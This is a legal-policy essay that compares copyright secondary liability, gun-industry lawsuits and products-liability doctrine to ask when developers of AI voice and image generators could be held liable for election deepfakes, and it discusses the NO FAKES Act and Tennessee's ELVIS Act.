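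In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa (2026) traces the idea to a 1911 case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel without permission and sold the film to middlemen. The Court remarked that a seller isn't to blame merely for knowing or supposing that a buyer will break the law. But Kalem was liable because it had advertised the film for public showings, which infringed the copyright.

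### The video recorder and the file-sharing programs

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners were taping television programs without permission. The Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement (helping or encouraging someone else to infringe) if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

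The Betamax passed the test because people mainly used it to record a program and watch it later. Some copyright owners had no objection to this, including the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, the children's television host, who testified that he was glad families could watch his show together at a convenient time. The Court held that such recording was lawful even when the owner did object. According to Ochoa, the justices had first voted 5–4 against Sony, and the result changed only because Sandra Day O'Connor reconsidered.

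Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast were giving away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. An appeals court ruled that *Sony* protected both companies because the programs had some lawful uses. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Grokster* (2005), holding that a company is liable for inducing its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", even if the product also has lawful uses.

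There was plenty of evidence of that object in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces:

- StreamCast courted the users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that was losing in court. An internal email discussed being ready "to capture the flood of their 32 million users".
- Grokster steered people who searched the web for "Napster" to its own site, and sent out a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted works.
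- StreamCast's chief technology officer said the company wanted to break the law openly enough to "get sued", because this would be good publicity.
- When users emailed to ask how to play copyrighted movies they had downloaded, the companies helped them.
- Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast even turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of outsiders it suspected of monitoring its network.
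- Both companies earned their money from advertising, so more copying meant more revenue.

The Court cautioned that the maker of a product with substantial lawful uses would not be liable solely because it failed to filter or solely because it earned advertising revenue. Each fact counted against the companies only because the other evidence had already made their purpose clear.

The justices also explained why they were willing to hold a supplier liable. When millions of people infringe, a copyright owner can't sue them all, and suing the distributor of the tool may be "the only practical alternative". This is similar to the economists' argument for pursuing developers when the creator of a deepfake is anonymous or can't pay damages.

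### *Cox v. Sony*

In the next major case, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, Sony owned record labels and sued as a copyright holder. The labels had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices over two years, each giving the internet address of a subscriber whose connection someone had apparently used to share music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and could end with disconnection. In those two years, it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

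A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious liability, a form of secondary liability that applies to someone who can control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Cox did not profit directly, because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. But the court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had knowingly kept serving repeat infringers to keep their money. It ordered a new trial on damages.

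All nine justices of the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither was true of Cox, and continuing to serve people it knew were infringing was not enough to make it liable.

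Ochoa criticizes the opinion. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, and Thomas dropped that standard without discussing those decisions. Ochoa also thinks Thomas missed the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no contact with buyers after selling them its recorders, so it couldn't have known which of them would infringe. Cox had a continuing relationship with every subscriber and could end it.

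Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability, but thought Cox would win under that doctrine too, because the notices identified an internet connection and not a person. Cox couldn't tell which member of a household had shared the music, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password, and identifying the infringer was even harder in hospitals and university housing. She also pointed out that under the majority's rule, as Mondaq quotes her, a provider would face no liability for selling a connection to a company it knows runs a website that "exclusively hosts illegally obtained copyrighted material".

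Lower courts may apply the rule less strictly. Ochoa reports that one court has already distinguished *Cox* on grounds he considers tenuous. He also expects copyright owners to rely more on vicarious liability, which the decision did not change.

### Three products under the *Cox* rule

Suppose a state has validly outlawed deepfakes that trick voters, and its courts apply the *Cox* rule to whoever supplied the tool.

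The developer of a general image model would be safe from liability, because the model has many lawful uses and so is not tailored to deception. This would hold even if the developer knew that some users fake pictures of candidates. Apparently, the developer could also receive a complaint about a particular account and leave it open, as Cox did.

Sotomayor's approach would be riskier for a company that hosts the model itself, because the company can see what each account requests and receives. If one account keeps requesting fake notices in election officials' names, and the company keeps serving it after reading the complaints, a court might infer that the company meant to help. The developer of an open-weight model sees none of this, so the two approaches give the same result for that developer.

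If a company advertises a voice cloner for imitating politicians, its liability depends on whether the advertisement promotes a wrongful use, because imitating a politician isn't wrong in itself. "Have the governor sing happy birthday to your dad" encourages something harmless and almost certainly lawful, while "Call voters as the governor, and nobody will know" encourages fraud. The cloner itself probably isn't tailored to deception, since it would work just as well for an audiobook narrator copying his own voice.

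Fine-tuning a model on a single candidate means training it further on recordings of that person until it imitates her well. The resulting model may also escape liability, even though it looks like the most suspicious of the three products, because it is capable of substantial lawful use. The candidate's campaign could use it to deliver her speeches in Spanish, and comedians could use it for parody. A plaintiff would need further evidence, such as sample scripts that give voters the wrong election date. It seems odd to treat a tool for imitating one politician in nearly the same way as a video recorder.

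A company's internal messages could matter for any of these products. An email proposing to find more customers who want fake robocalls is evidence of purpose, while one that only reports that a customer made such a call proves knowledge, which isn't enough. But plaintiffs usually get such emails only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents, and a judge may dismiss a case before then if the plaintiff can point only to misuse by customers.

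Missing safeguards can support other evidence of intent, as they did in *Grokster*, but they can't prove intent on their own. A company that switched off a working filter because its sales team wanted more political customers would probably face a greater risk of liability than a company that had never built one.

On the public evidence, an inducement claim against ElevenLabs over the New Hampshire robocall would fail, because nothing in the FCC's account suggests that the company encouraged anyone to deceive voters with Biden's voice.

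### Where the comparison with copyright breaks down

The *Grokster* rule requires that users actually infringe, which was easy to show for file sharing. The studios' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, and although the companies disputed that figure, they conceded that most downloads were illegal. Deepfakes are harder to classify because the same clip can be a joke on a comedian's page and a fraud when it arrives by phone.

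Inducement also requires an unlawful act by the user, and many political deepfakes are lawful in the United States. A state can ban deceptive election deepfakes, but if a court strikes down the ban, any inducement claim that relies on it fails too. Kramer did break other laws, on phone calls and voter intimidation, but a voice-cloning company would have induced those violations only if it had encouraged them, and not just the imitation of a voice.

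Copyright law also gives a plaintiff a clear right and a good reason to sue. The owner of a song can identify the copied recording and collect statutory damages without proving a loss, which is how the jury in *Cox* reached $1 billion. A voter deceived by a deepfake has lost no property. The candidate has a better claim, perhaps for defamation or misuse of her voice, but her interests differ from the voters'. She may sue over an embarrassing parody that fools nobody, and she is unlikely to sue over a fake that flatters her.

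*Cox* also doesn't bind courts outside copyright. Thomas relied partly on the fact that the Copyright Act doesn't mention secondary liability. In trademark law, a 1982 Supreme Court decision still makes a manufacturer liable if it keeps supplying someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that standard. Until one of them succeeds, a judge looking for a precedent on deepfakes could reasonably choose *Cox* or the trademark decision, or turn to aiding and abetting, the doctrine at issue in recent Supreme Court cases about terrorism and guns.

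### The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

A legislature can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the imitated person a right to sue and defining the forbidden tools itself. Tennessee did so in the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect on July 1, 2024. A person can sue anyone who makes available software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. The act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. It clearly doesn't cover a general image model. It is less clear whether it covers a program that will clone any voice, because the program's only function is to copy voices but many customers use it to copy their own.

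The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), has a more detailed test. It would give everyone a right to control "highly realistic" computer-generated versions of their own voice or appearance, which it calls digital replicas. A company or individual would be liable for supplying a tool that meets any one of three conditions:

- it is "primarily designed to produce" replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorization
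- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that
- the supplier, or someone working with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for that purpose

Congress used very similar wording in 1998 to ban tools for breaking the digital locks on movies and music. The second and third conditions resemble the two routes in *Cox*. The first condition goes further than *Cox*, because a tool can be designed mainly for an unauthorized purpose and still be capable of other uses. The model fine-tuned on one candidate would therefore probably violate the bill, unless the candidate had agreed to it.

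The supplier must also know that the tool fits the description, or deliberately avoid finding out. Even then, a supplier that is not an "online service" under the bill's definition can escape liability by withdrawing the tool as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. A supplier whose tool meets none of the three conditions is not liable for what users make with it, so general-purpose generators would be protected.

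Exceptions cover news, commentary, satire and parody, brief or negligible uses, and documentaries and biographies that don't pass the replica off as a genuine recording. But these depend on how someone uses a particular replica, and it isn't obvious how a court should apply them to a tool that both comedians and fraudsters use. Labeling the replica as AI-made would not be a defense.

The damages are modest. A typical company that supplied a forbidden tool would owe $25,000 per product, not per deepfake, unless the victim's losses and the company's profits came to more. An individual would owe at least $5,000. If the bill had been law in January 2024, Biden could have sued Kramer for at least that much over the recording, and the court could have added punitive damages. The voters who received the call could not have sued under the bill.

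The bill is not yet law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate on September 30, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would leave in place the ELVIS Act's tool provision and state laws on election deepfakes.

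Mullin (2026) objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech. The risk comes mainly from letting platforms keep their protection from lawsuits by removing a replica after a complaint. But the 2026 version lets the person who posted the replica object, which earlier drafts did not, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

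That may not help much during a campaign, because the person must provide a notarized signature and the platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the post. A candidate who complained about a parody two weeks before an election could keep it offline until voting ended. A knowingly false complaint would cost the sender at least $25,000, but that might not deter a well-funded campaign.

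### What an intent rule encourages companies to do

Under the *Cox* rule, the cheapest way for a developer to avoid liability is to have a lawyer review its advertisements. If the developer hasn't induced anyone to misuse its tool, it owes no damages with or without a filter, so it has no more financial reason to install one than it would if only creators were liable.

Some visible enforcement does help a defendant. Thomas cited Cox's warnings, suspensions and disconnections as evidence that it had discouraged infringement, although Cox had received 163,148 notices and made only 32 disconnections in two years. A generator's developer could reasonably conclude that occasionally enforcing a ban on deception in its terms of service would protect it in court about as well as a good filter.

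Under the NO FAKES Act, careful wording would similarly help companies avoid liability. A company that advertises a clone of a named senator risks liability, but if it sold the same software with the slogan "any voice in ten seconds", it would have a decent argument that it never promoted replicas of a "specifically identified" person. The bill also states that platforms have no duty to look for replicas beyond acting on complaints.

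The intent rule has two advantages over making developers pay for all the harm. A developer has no reason to block every request that names a politician, so satirists and campaigns can keep using its tools. It also has less reason to avoid testing, because knowing that people misuse its model doesn't make it liable. It could count the deceptive requests that get through and even publish the figure, though a message from its sales staff welcoming that figure could be evidence of intent.

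## Lawsuits against firearm manufacturers

Since the late 1990s, shooting victims and city governments have sued gun companies over crimes committed with guns. A gunmaker, like the developer of a voice-cloning model, sells something with many lawful uses and rarely knows the person who misuses it. Courts in copyright cases now look mostly at the supplier's intent, while gun cases depend heavily on whether the supplier itself broke a law about selling or advertising. This gives legislatures more say over what suppliers must do.

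### The city lawsuits and the 2005 immunity statute

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 4 distributors and 12 gun stores for creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. The city wanted to recover what gun violence cost its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans argued that manufacturers should have used technology to stop anyone but the registered owner from firing a gun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), plaintiffs representing 30 states eventually brought similar suits. Most failed, but in 2003 a federal court in New York found that the industry had created a public nuisance. It dismissed the case only because the plaintiff, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was not entitled to sue.

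Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which generally bars civil suits against gun manufacturers, distributors and dealers over other people's criminal misuse of guns. Supporters said a single successful lawsuit could destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that the bill granted "an immunity no other industry in America has today". An earlier version would have let victims sue over gross negligence or recklessness, but Congress left that exception out of the final act.

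PLCAA has several exceptions, including one for defective guns. Most of the later litigation concerns the predicate exception, which lets a suit go ahead if the company "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. The violation must also be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning it led to the harm directly enough for the company to be responsible. Congress's examples include falsifying sales records and helping to sell a gun to someone federal law forbids to own one. In 2012 a New York appeals court applied the exception to a suit by an injured student and his father. They alleged that a dealer had sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction, and that the defendants had knowingly broken federal gun laws.

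Courts have disagreed about which other statutes are "applicable" to gun sales. Two federal appeals courts held that general nuisance laws are not applicable, while an Indiana appeals court held that the state's nuisance law was. If every general law counted, the exception would allow nearly all the suits that Congress wanted to stop.

### Liability for advertising in *Soto v. Bushmaster*

In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, victims' families sued under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which covers businesses of every kind. They said the defendants had promoted the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" rather than for hunting or self-defense. They also said the gunman, who had dreamed as a child of joining the Army, chose the rifle over the other guns available to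 him because of its military image.

The Connecticut Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019. It held that a statute is "applicable" to gun marketing if it can be applied to it, and that states have traditionally used consumer protection laws to police the advertising of dangerous products. Remington, the principal defendant, settled for $73 million in 2022, after two bankruptcies, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman, which would have been hard to prove.

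A state could use the same kind of law against a company that advertised a voice cloner as a way to fool voters, without first passing a deepfake statute. But as under the copyright rule, a developer could avoid the risk just by advertising more carefully.

### Mexico's lawsuit and the test for aiding and abetting

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor. By its government's estimate, smugglers were bringing 200,000 guns a year into the country from the United States. To get around PLCAA, Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales, including sales to straw purchasers, who buy guns for people who may not lawfully have them. It made three allegations:

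- The manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers.
- They did not impose controls on their distribution networks that would have prevented such sales.
- They designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* describes the judges' hypothetical, in which a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer stand side by side at the border and pass ten guns along to ten customers, eight of them well-known cartel agents. The manufacturer then adjusts its advertising to attract the cartel and fills the next order. The judges thought Mexico's allegations were fairly similar.

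In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, decided on June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan relied heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies had done too little to stop it. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies' relationship with the group was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". A plaintiff who can't tie the defendant's help to a particular wrong has to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

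Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with, or even named the dealers. Manufacturers usually sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and Kagan saw little reason to believe that manufacturers follow what individual dealers do "two levels down". Mexico alleged that the manufacturers supplied rogue dealers on the same terms as honest ones. Supplying all dealers while knowing that some unidentified ones break the law showed indifference to the crimes rather than participation in them.

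Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case against a drug wholesaler that had encouraged a small-town doctor to buy enormous quantities of morphine, partly by offering discounts. The Court upheld the wholesaler's conspiracy conviction because the company had actively promoted sales it knew were feeding an illegal trade.

Mexico's complaint about missing controls failed because aiding and abetting usually requires a company to act, and failing to police an independent retailer is an omission. Its allegations about design and marketing did not establish aiding and abetting either. The military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names that Mexico cited are widely legal and also appeal to many buyers with no connection to a cartel. A voice-cloning company could make the same argument, since its honest customers also want a convincing copy.

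The decision leaves room for a more specific complaint. Mexico has a separate suit in Arizona against five dealers, and a writer in Just Security who signed a brief supporting Mexico in the Supreme Court thinks a manufacturer could still be liable if it actively helped traffickers. But the test unfortunately discourages manufacturers from studying which dealers supply criminals, because a plaintiff would need to show that the manufacturer knew.

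### New York's "reasonable controls and procedures"

New York removed some of that advantage in 2021 by passing a nuisance law specifically about guns. Section 898-b of its General Business Law forbids gun companies to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct in making, selling or marketing guns. It also requires those that do business in the state to "establish and utilize reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent people from unlawfully possessing, using, marketing or selling their products there.

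The statute's examples of such controls include security against theft, screening to prevent sales to straw purchasers and traffickers, and measures against false advertising. The state attorney general, city lawyers and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Under this law, a company that never checks who sells its guns can't rely on the argument that won the Mexican case, because failing to check may itself be a violation.

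The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, and 14 companies challenged the law before anyone had enforced it against them. The Second Circuit ruled against them in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). It held that Section 898 expressly regulates guns and so can serve as the violated statute under PLCAA's predicate exception. Because the plaintiffs challenged the law on its face, they had to show that it would be invalid in every application. The court easily thought of a valid one, in which a manufacturer knowingly fails to run background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to someone who then commits a shooting. The court also rejected the argument that "reasonable" was too vague, since many laws use the word.

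Judge Dennis Jacobs reluctantly agreed with the result. He called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA" and noted that Governor Andrew Cuomo had said it would "right the wrong" done by Congress. He thought plaintiffs would still have to prove the knowledge and proximate cause that PLCAA requires, even though New York's law also covers recklessness and has no express proximate cause requirement.

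When the industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, Clement, Murphy and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reply Brief for Petitioners* that New York had revived the suits Congress had barred. They said a company could obey every specific rule about gun sales and still lose if a court later decided that its controls were not "reasonable". James, Underwood and colleagues replied for New York in *Brief in Opposition* that Congress had wanted to stop judges and juries, but not elected legislatures, from creating new liability for gun companies.

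Both sides can quote PLCAA, which condemns both suits over harm "solely caused" by others and attempts to use the courts to get around legislatures. New York has the stronger textual argument, since its statute is plainly "applicable" to gun sales. The industry is probably right that many members of Congress who voted for PLCAA would be dismayed by the result.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 15, 2026, according to Stempel (2026), in *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*. The refusal leaves the Second Circuit's ruling in place but sets no national precedent. About ten other states have similar laws. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, reports that in September the Third Circuit allowed the foundation's challenge to New Jersey's version to proceed. Turley considers that law invalid.

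New York has already used its statute against sellers of "ghost gun" kits, parts that a buyer can assemble into a gun with no serial number. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the state alleges that one seller, Indie Guns, advertised its products as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE" and said it helped customers evade gun laws. A case against a manufacturer that advertised responsibly and broke no specific rule will be a harder test of the statute.

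### A similar duty for AI companies

A legislature could adapt Section 898-b to generative models. The central sentence might read: "A company that offers a voice or image generator in this state shall establish and use reasonable controls to prevent people from using it unlawfully to deceive voters about when, where or whether they may vote." Its examples of reasonable controls could include:

- refusing to produce voting instructions in the voice of a public official without that official's consent
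- investigating credible complaints and suspending accounts that break the rules
- keeping records that would let investigators trace a recording to an account
- not advertising the product as a means of deception

Under such a law, someone suing ElevenLabs over the New Hampshire robocall would not have to prove that the company knew about Kramer or encouraged him. The dispute would be over what controls the company had in January 2024 and whether better ones would have stopped the magician. A legislature could choose to require proof that the company knew its controls were inadequate, as PLCAA in effect does for guns.

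The word "reasonable" would cause more trouble for AI generators than it does for guns, because a filter's burden includes the lawful speech it blocks. New York's list of controls is explicitly not exhaustive, so a gun company that adopts every control on it may still be liable. Jacobs thought a law of this kind should "give notice of its requirements sufficient to allow compliance with confidence". That is good advice for generators even where PLCAA is irrelevant, because a vague duty encourages over-blocking. A legislature could reduce that risk by making the list a safe harbor, though it would have to update the list regularly.

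### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because PLCAA blocked the easier claim that the manufacturers had been careless. Congress has passed no equivalent of PLCAA for AI companies, though whether Section 230 protects them is a separate dispute. Someone suing a developer could argue that a careful company would have refused the request, or that the generator was defectively designed, without proving that the company took part in anyone's fraud.

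Such a claim could fail even without an immunity statute. In 2003, before PLCAA, a New York appeals court held that gun manufacturers had no duty to control other people to keep them from harming others. An AI developer would cite decisions like that one. The plaintiff would reply that a company running its own generator has far more control over what its customers do than a gun manufacturer does.

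A gunmaker loses control of a gun after selling it, usually to a distributor, and may never learn who eventually buys it. A company that hosts a generator handles every request itself, as ElevenLabs's software did with Kramer's script. A plaintiff could therefore identify a specific act of assistance, with a known time and account, which Mexico could not do.

But a company does not necessarily know what is recorded on its servers. The Supreme Court did not treat Twitter as a participant merely because its servers held the Islamic State's posts. A generator does more than a social network, because it makes the deceptive recording to order, and a court might well count that as active help, although it serves every customer on the same terms, and equal treatment helped the gun manufacturers. The plaintiff's case would be much stronger if the company had read complaints about an account and then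 offered its owner a discount, as the morphine wholesaler did.

Releasing an open-weight model is more like selling a gun, and in some ways it leaves the developer with even less control. A gun has a serial number, a licensed dealer must record who bought it, and police can often trace it from a crime scene to that first sale. A model file can be copied without limit, and the copies need not include any record of where they came from.

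A duty to screen customers and suspend accounts would therefore have little effect on the developer of an open-weight model. A court could judge only whether the developer's choices before release were "reasonable", and it would in effect be deciding whether anyone may release such a model. Legislators should make that decision openly. Advertising is easier to judge. A developer that promoted its voice model as uncensored and untraceable, with sample scripts for robocalls, would resemble Indie Guns more than Smith & Wesson.

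Harm from a deepfake is also much harder to prove than harm from a gun. A gunshot victim has an injury, medical bills and often a gun to trace. A deceived voter may not know she was deceived, and because ballots are secret, nobody can show how many votes a deepfake changed. Proximate cause would be very hard to establish unless the deepfake gave false voting instructions and a particular voter stayed home because of them.

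Public nuisance suits fit this kind of diffuse harm better than private ones, because the state can sue on behalf of everyone affected. But most state attorneys general are elected politicians, and one could sue the company whose generator produced a damaging parody of her own party's candidate while ignoring similar parodies of the other side. This risk is much smaller under New York's gun law.

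Both kinds of law also involve constitutional rights. The Second Amendment protects gun ownership, and the industry warned that ruinous lawsuits could leave Americans with fewer guns to buy, but its appeal was based on the conflict with PLCAA rather than on the amendment. Deepfakes are speech, so a duty to refuse certain requests would immediately face a First Amendment challenge.

New York's victory would be of limited help in that case. Courts demand more precision from laws that affect speech, so "reasonable controls" might be too vague for a generator even if it is clear enough for a gun shop. Challengers in First Amendment cases also don't have to prove that a law is invalid in every application. They can have it struck down on its face if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its legitimate uses. One convincing example of a valid lawsuit was enough to save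 Section 898-b, but it would not save a deepfake law that also restricted a great deal of satire.

### Whether immunity changed what gun companies did

PLCAA's effects could show how an industry behaves when it stops worrying about liability, but the evidence is thin. *How the Gun Industry Has Changed since PLCAA*, by the gun-control group Giffords, contends that gun advertising became more extreme after 2005 as companies tried to sell more guns to existing customers. Giffords campaigns against the law, and a change in advertising doesn't prove that PLCAA caused it.

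Gius (2024), in *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, tried to measure the law's effect on gun sales. Since no state-level sales figures exist, he used federal background checks in all 50 states from 1999 to 2016, and adjusted for differences such as income, education and unemployment. He found that the law was associated with about 42 more handgun checks a year per 1,000 people, nearly as many as the whole-period average of 45. He found no significant change for rifles and shotguns, and concluded that the law had contributed to an increase in the supply of handguns.

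That conclusion is much stronger than the study's design can support. PLCAA took effect in every state at once, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. Gius also adjusted for each year separately, which should have removed any nationwide change, including the law's effect, so it is unclear how he could still estimate it. Other national events mattered too. In the same analysis, having a Democratic president was associated with an even larger increase, about 70 handgun checks per 1,000 people, and Barack Obama took office a little over three years after PLCAA passed.

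Background checks are also a doubtful measure of gun sales. Gius acknowledges that one check can lead to several purchases or none. He calculates his handgun figures by subtracting rifle and shotgun checks from total checks, so they apparently include checks for gun permits, which need not involve a sale.

Even a reliable estimate of extra sales would not show whether a company that can't be sued takes fewer precautions, which is the question that matters most for AI developers. The newer state laws might allow a better study, because some states adopted them in different years and most have not adopted them. A researcher could compare how carefully dealers screen buyers in states with and without them. Manufacturers would be harder to study, since one that tightened its rules to satisfy New York might apply them nationwide.

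## The case for treating an unsafe generator as a defective product

AI developers have no immunity statute like the gun industry's, so someone harmed by a deepfake can sue the developer of the generator that made it on the ordinary ground that the product was badly designed. This is probably the strongest legal argument for making developers pay for deepfakes, but its leading advocates doubt that it would work for election deepfakes.

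### The argument for suing the developer

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues favor holding developers liable partly because they see problems with suing creators and platforms and think new regulation would take years. The companies that make the generators also have money, know about the misuse and can change the design for every user at once. Courts could start holding them liable immediately, because American judges developed products liability law themselves, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s.

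A product can be defective because it was badly made, came with inadequate warnings, or had an unsafe design. For design defects, courts usually apply a risk-utility test, under which a product is defective if it lacks a cost-effective safety measure. This test is close to Hand's formula for negligence, although judges often describe liability for design defects as strict. In practice, the plaintiff has to name the missing safeguard and show that it was affordable and would have prevented or reduced her harm.

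Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose two safeguards against sexual deepfakes. The first is a watermark or other data in the file that would show it was AI-made and let the company trace it to a user through a registered account or an internet address. Synthesia, an AI video company, adopted such marks after people used its software for misinformation, and it keeps a record of every video. The second safeguard limits the use of identifiable people. For instance, a generator might produce sexual images from a written description but not from an uploaded photo of a classmate. A company that took these precautions would owe nothing for deepfakes that people still managed to make.

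The risk-utility test works well for sexual deepfakes because hardly anyone has a defensible reason to make a sexual image of a real person without her consent, so a filter would block few legitimate requests. A filter for political deepfakes would block more of them. The article's claim that AI companies include no safety measures weakens its case, since it also describes Synthesia's. If a company already has a filter, the plaintiff must prove that a better one was affordable.

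### Who the victim is

A plaintiff must also show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think courts should recognize a duty to the women and girls depicted in sexual deepfakes, whose injuries are now easy to foresee. They compare the developer to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. They concede that courts will probably not find such a duty for political deepfakes, because no specific individual suffers "harm to democracy".

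That concession may go too far. In their own example, a video released the night before an election shows a candidate named Alice falsely announcing that she has withdrawn. Alice is as identifiable as any victim of a sexual deepfake, and a developer could foresee that somebody would do this to a candidate. The First Amendment would be a greater obstacle for her, because it makes it hard for public figures to recover damages for false speech. The concession is more convincing when applied to the voters who believed the video and to the general public.

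### Whether safeguards against sexual deepfakes would protect elections

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues still expect elections to benefit indirectly, because companies that install safeguards against sexual deepfakes will make political ones harder to pass off as real. A political deepfake might show a candidate standing at a lectern and admitting to taking bribes.

A limit on sexual images of identifiable people would not block an election deepfake that has no sexual content. Even a general ban on uploading photos of real people might not block it, because a model trained on thousands of pictures of a famous politician can often produce her face from her name alone. Such a ban therefore protects a high-school student much better than a president. A company could refuse to depict real people at all, but that would block far too many legitimate uses.

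The recent changes to Grok were similarly narrow. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images of real people, its developer, xAI, restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Reuters found in February that Grok was still making sexualized images. But even a perfect block on revealing clothing would not stop a deepfake of a candidate in a suit. A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, which xAI failed to block in court, has the same gap. Companies face $500,000 fines under the law, but only for tools that make sexualized images without consent, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

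A court order could do more. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI, now called SpaceXSI, over sexualized images of her. She wants the court to require permanent technical measures to stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her, which would presumably also cover a fake speech. The company says she isn't entitled to such an order. Even if granted, it would protect only one politician.

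Traceability is more likely to help. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that companies might apply it whenever users depict real people, which would include the candidate at the lectern. If the mark survived and a platform displayed it, viewers could learn that the speech was fake. Investigators could also trace it to an account, though perhaps not before the vote. In New Hampshire, they identified Kramer only after the primary.

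The New Hampshire deepfake was a voice on the telephone, so voters had no file to inspect. Lawsuits over sexual images would give a voice-cloning company like ElevenLabs little reason to change anything. The article responds to the objection that determined deceivers will get around safeguards by arguing that safeguards need only create small obstacles that discourage casual users. That is plausible for teenagers, but less so for a political consultant who can pay someone else to deal with the software.

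### Whether AI software is a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as "tangible personal property", which does not obviously include a generator. The best-known decision to the contrary is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that strict liability does not apply to software because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

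On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On that reasoning, someone suing over a deepfake would have a stronger claim if they objected to the app's failure to keep a record of its users, which is a design choice, than if they objected to the false speech it produced, which looks like expression.

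Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed claims against Google too, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component and played a substantial part in building it into the app. Similar reasoning could make the developer of a voice model liable for a defective app that another company built on it, but probably not if the developer had only published the model.

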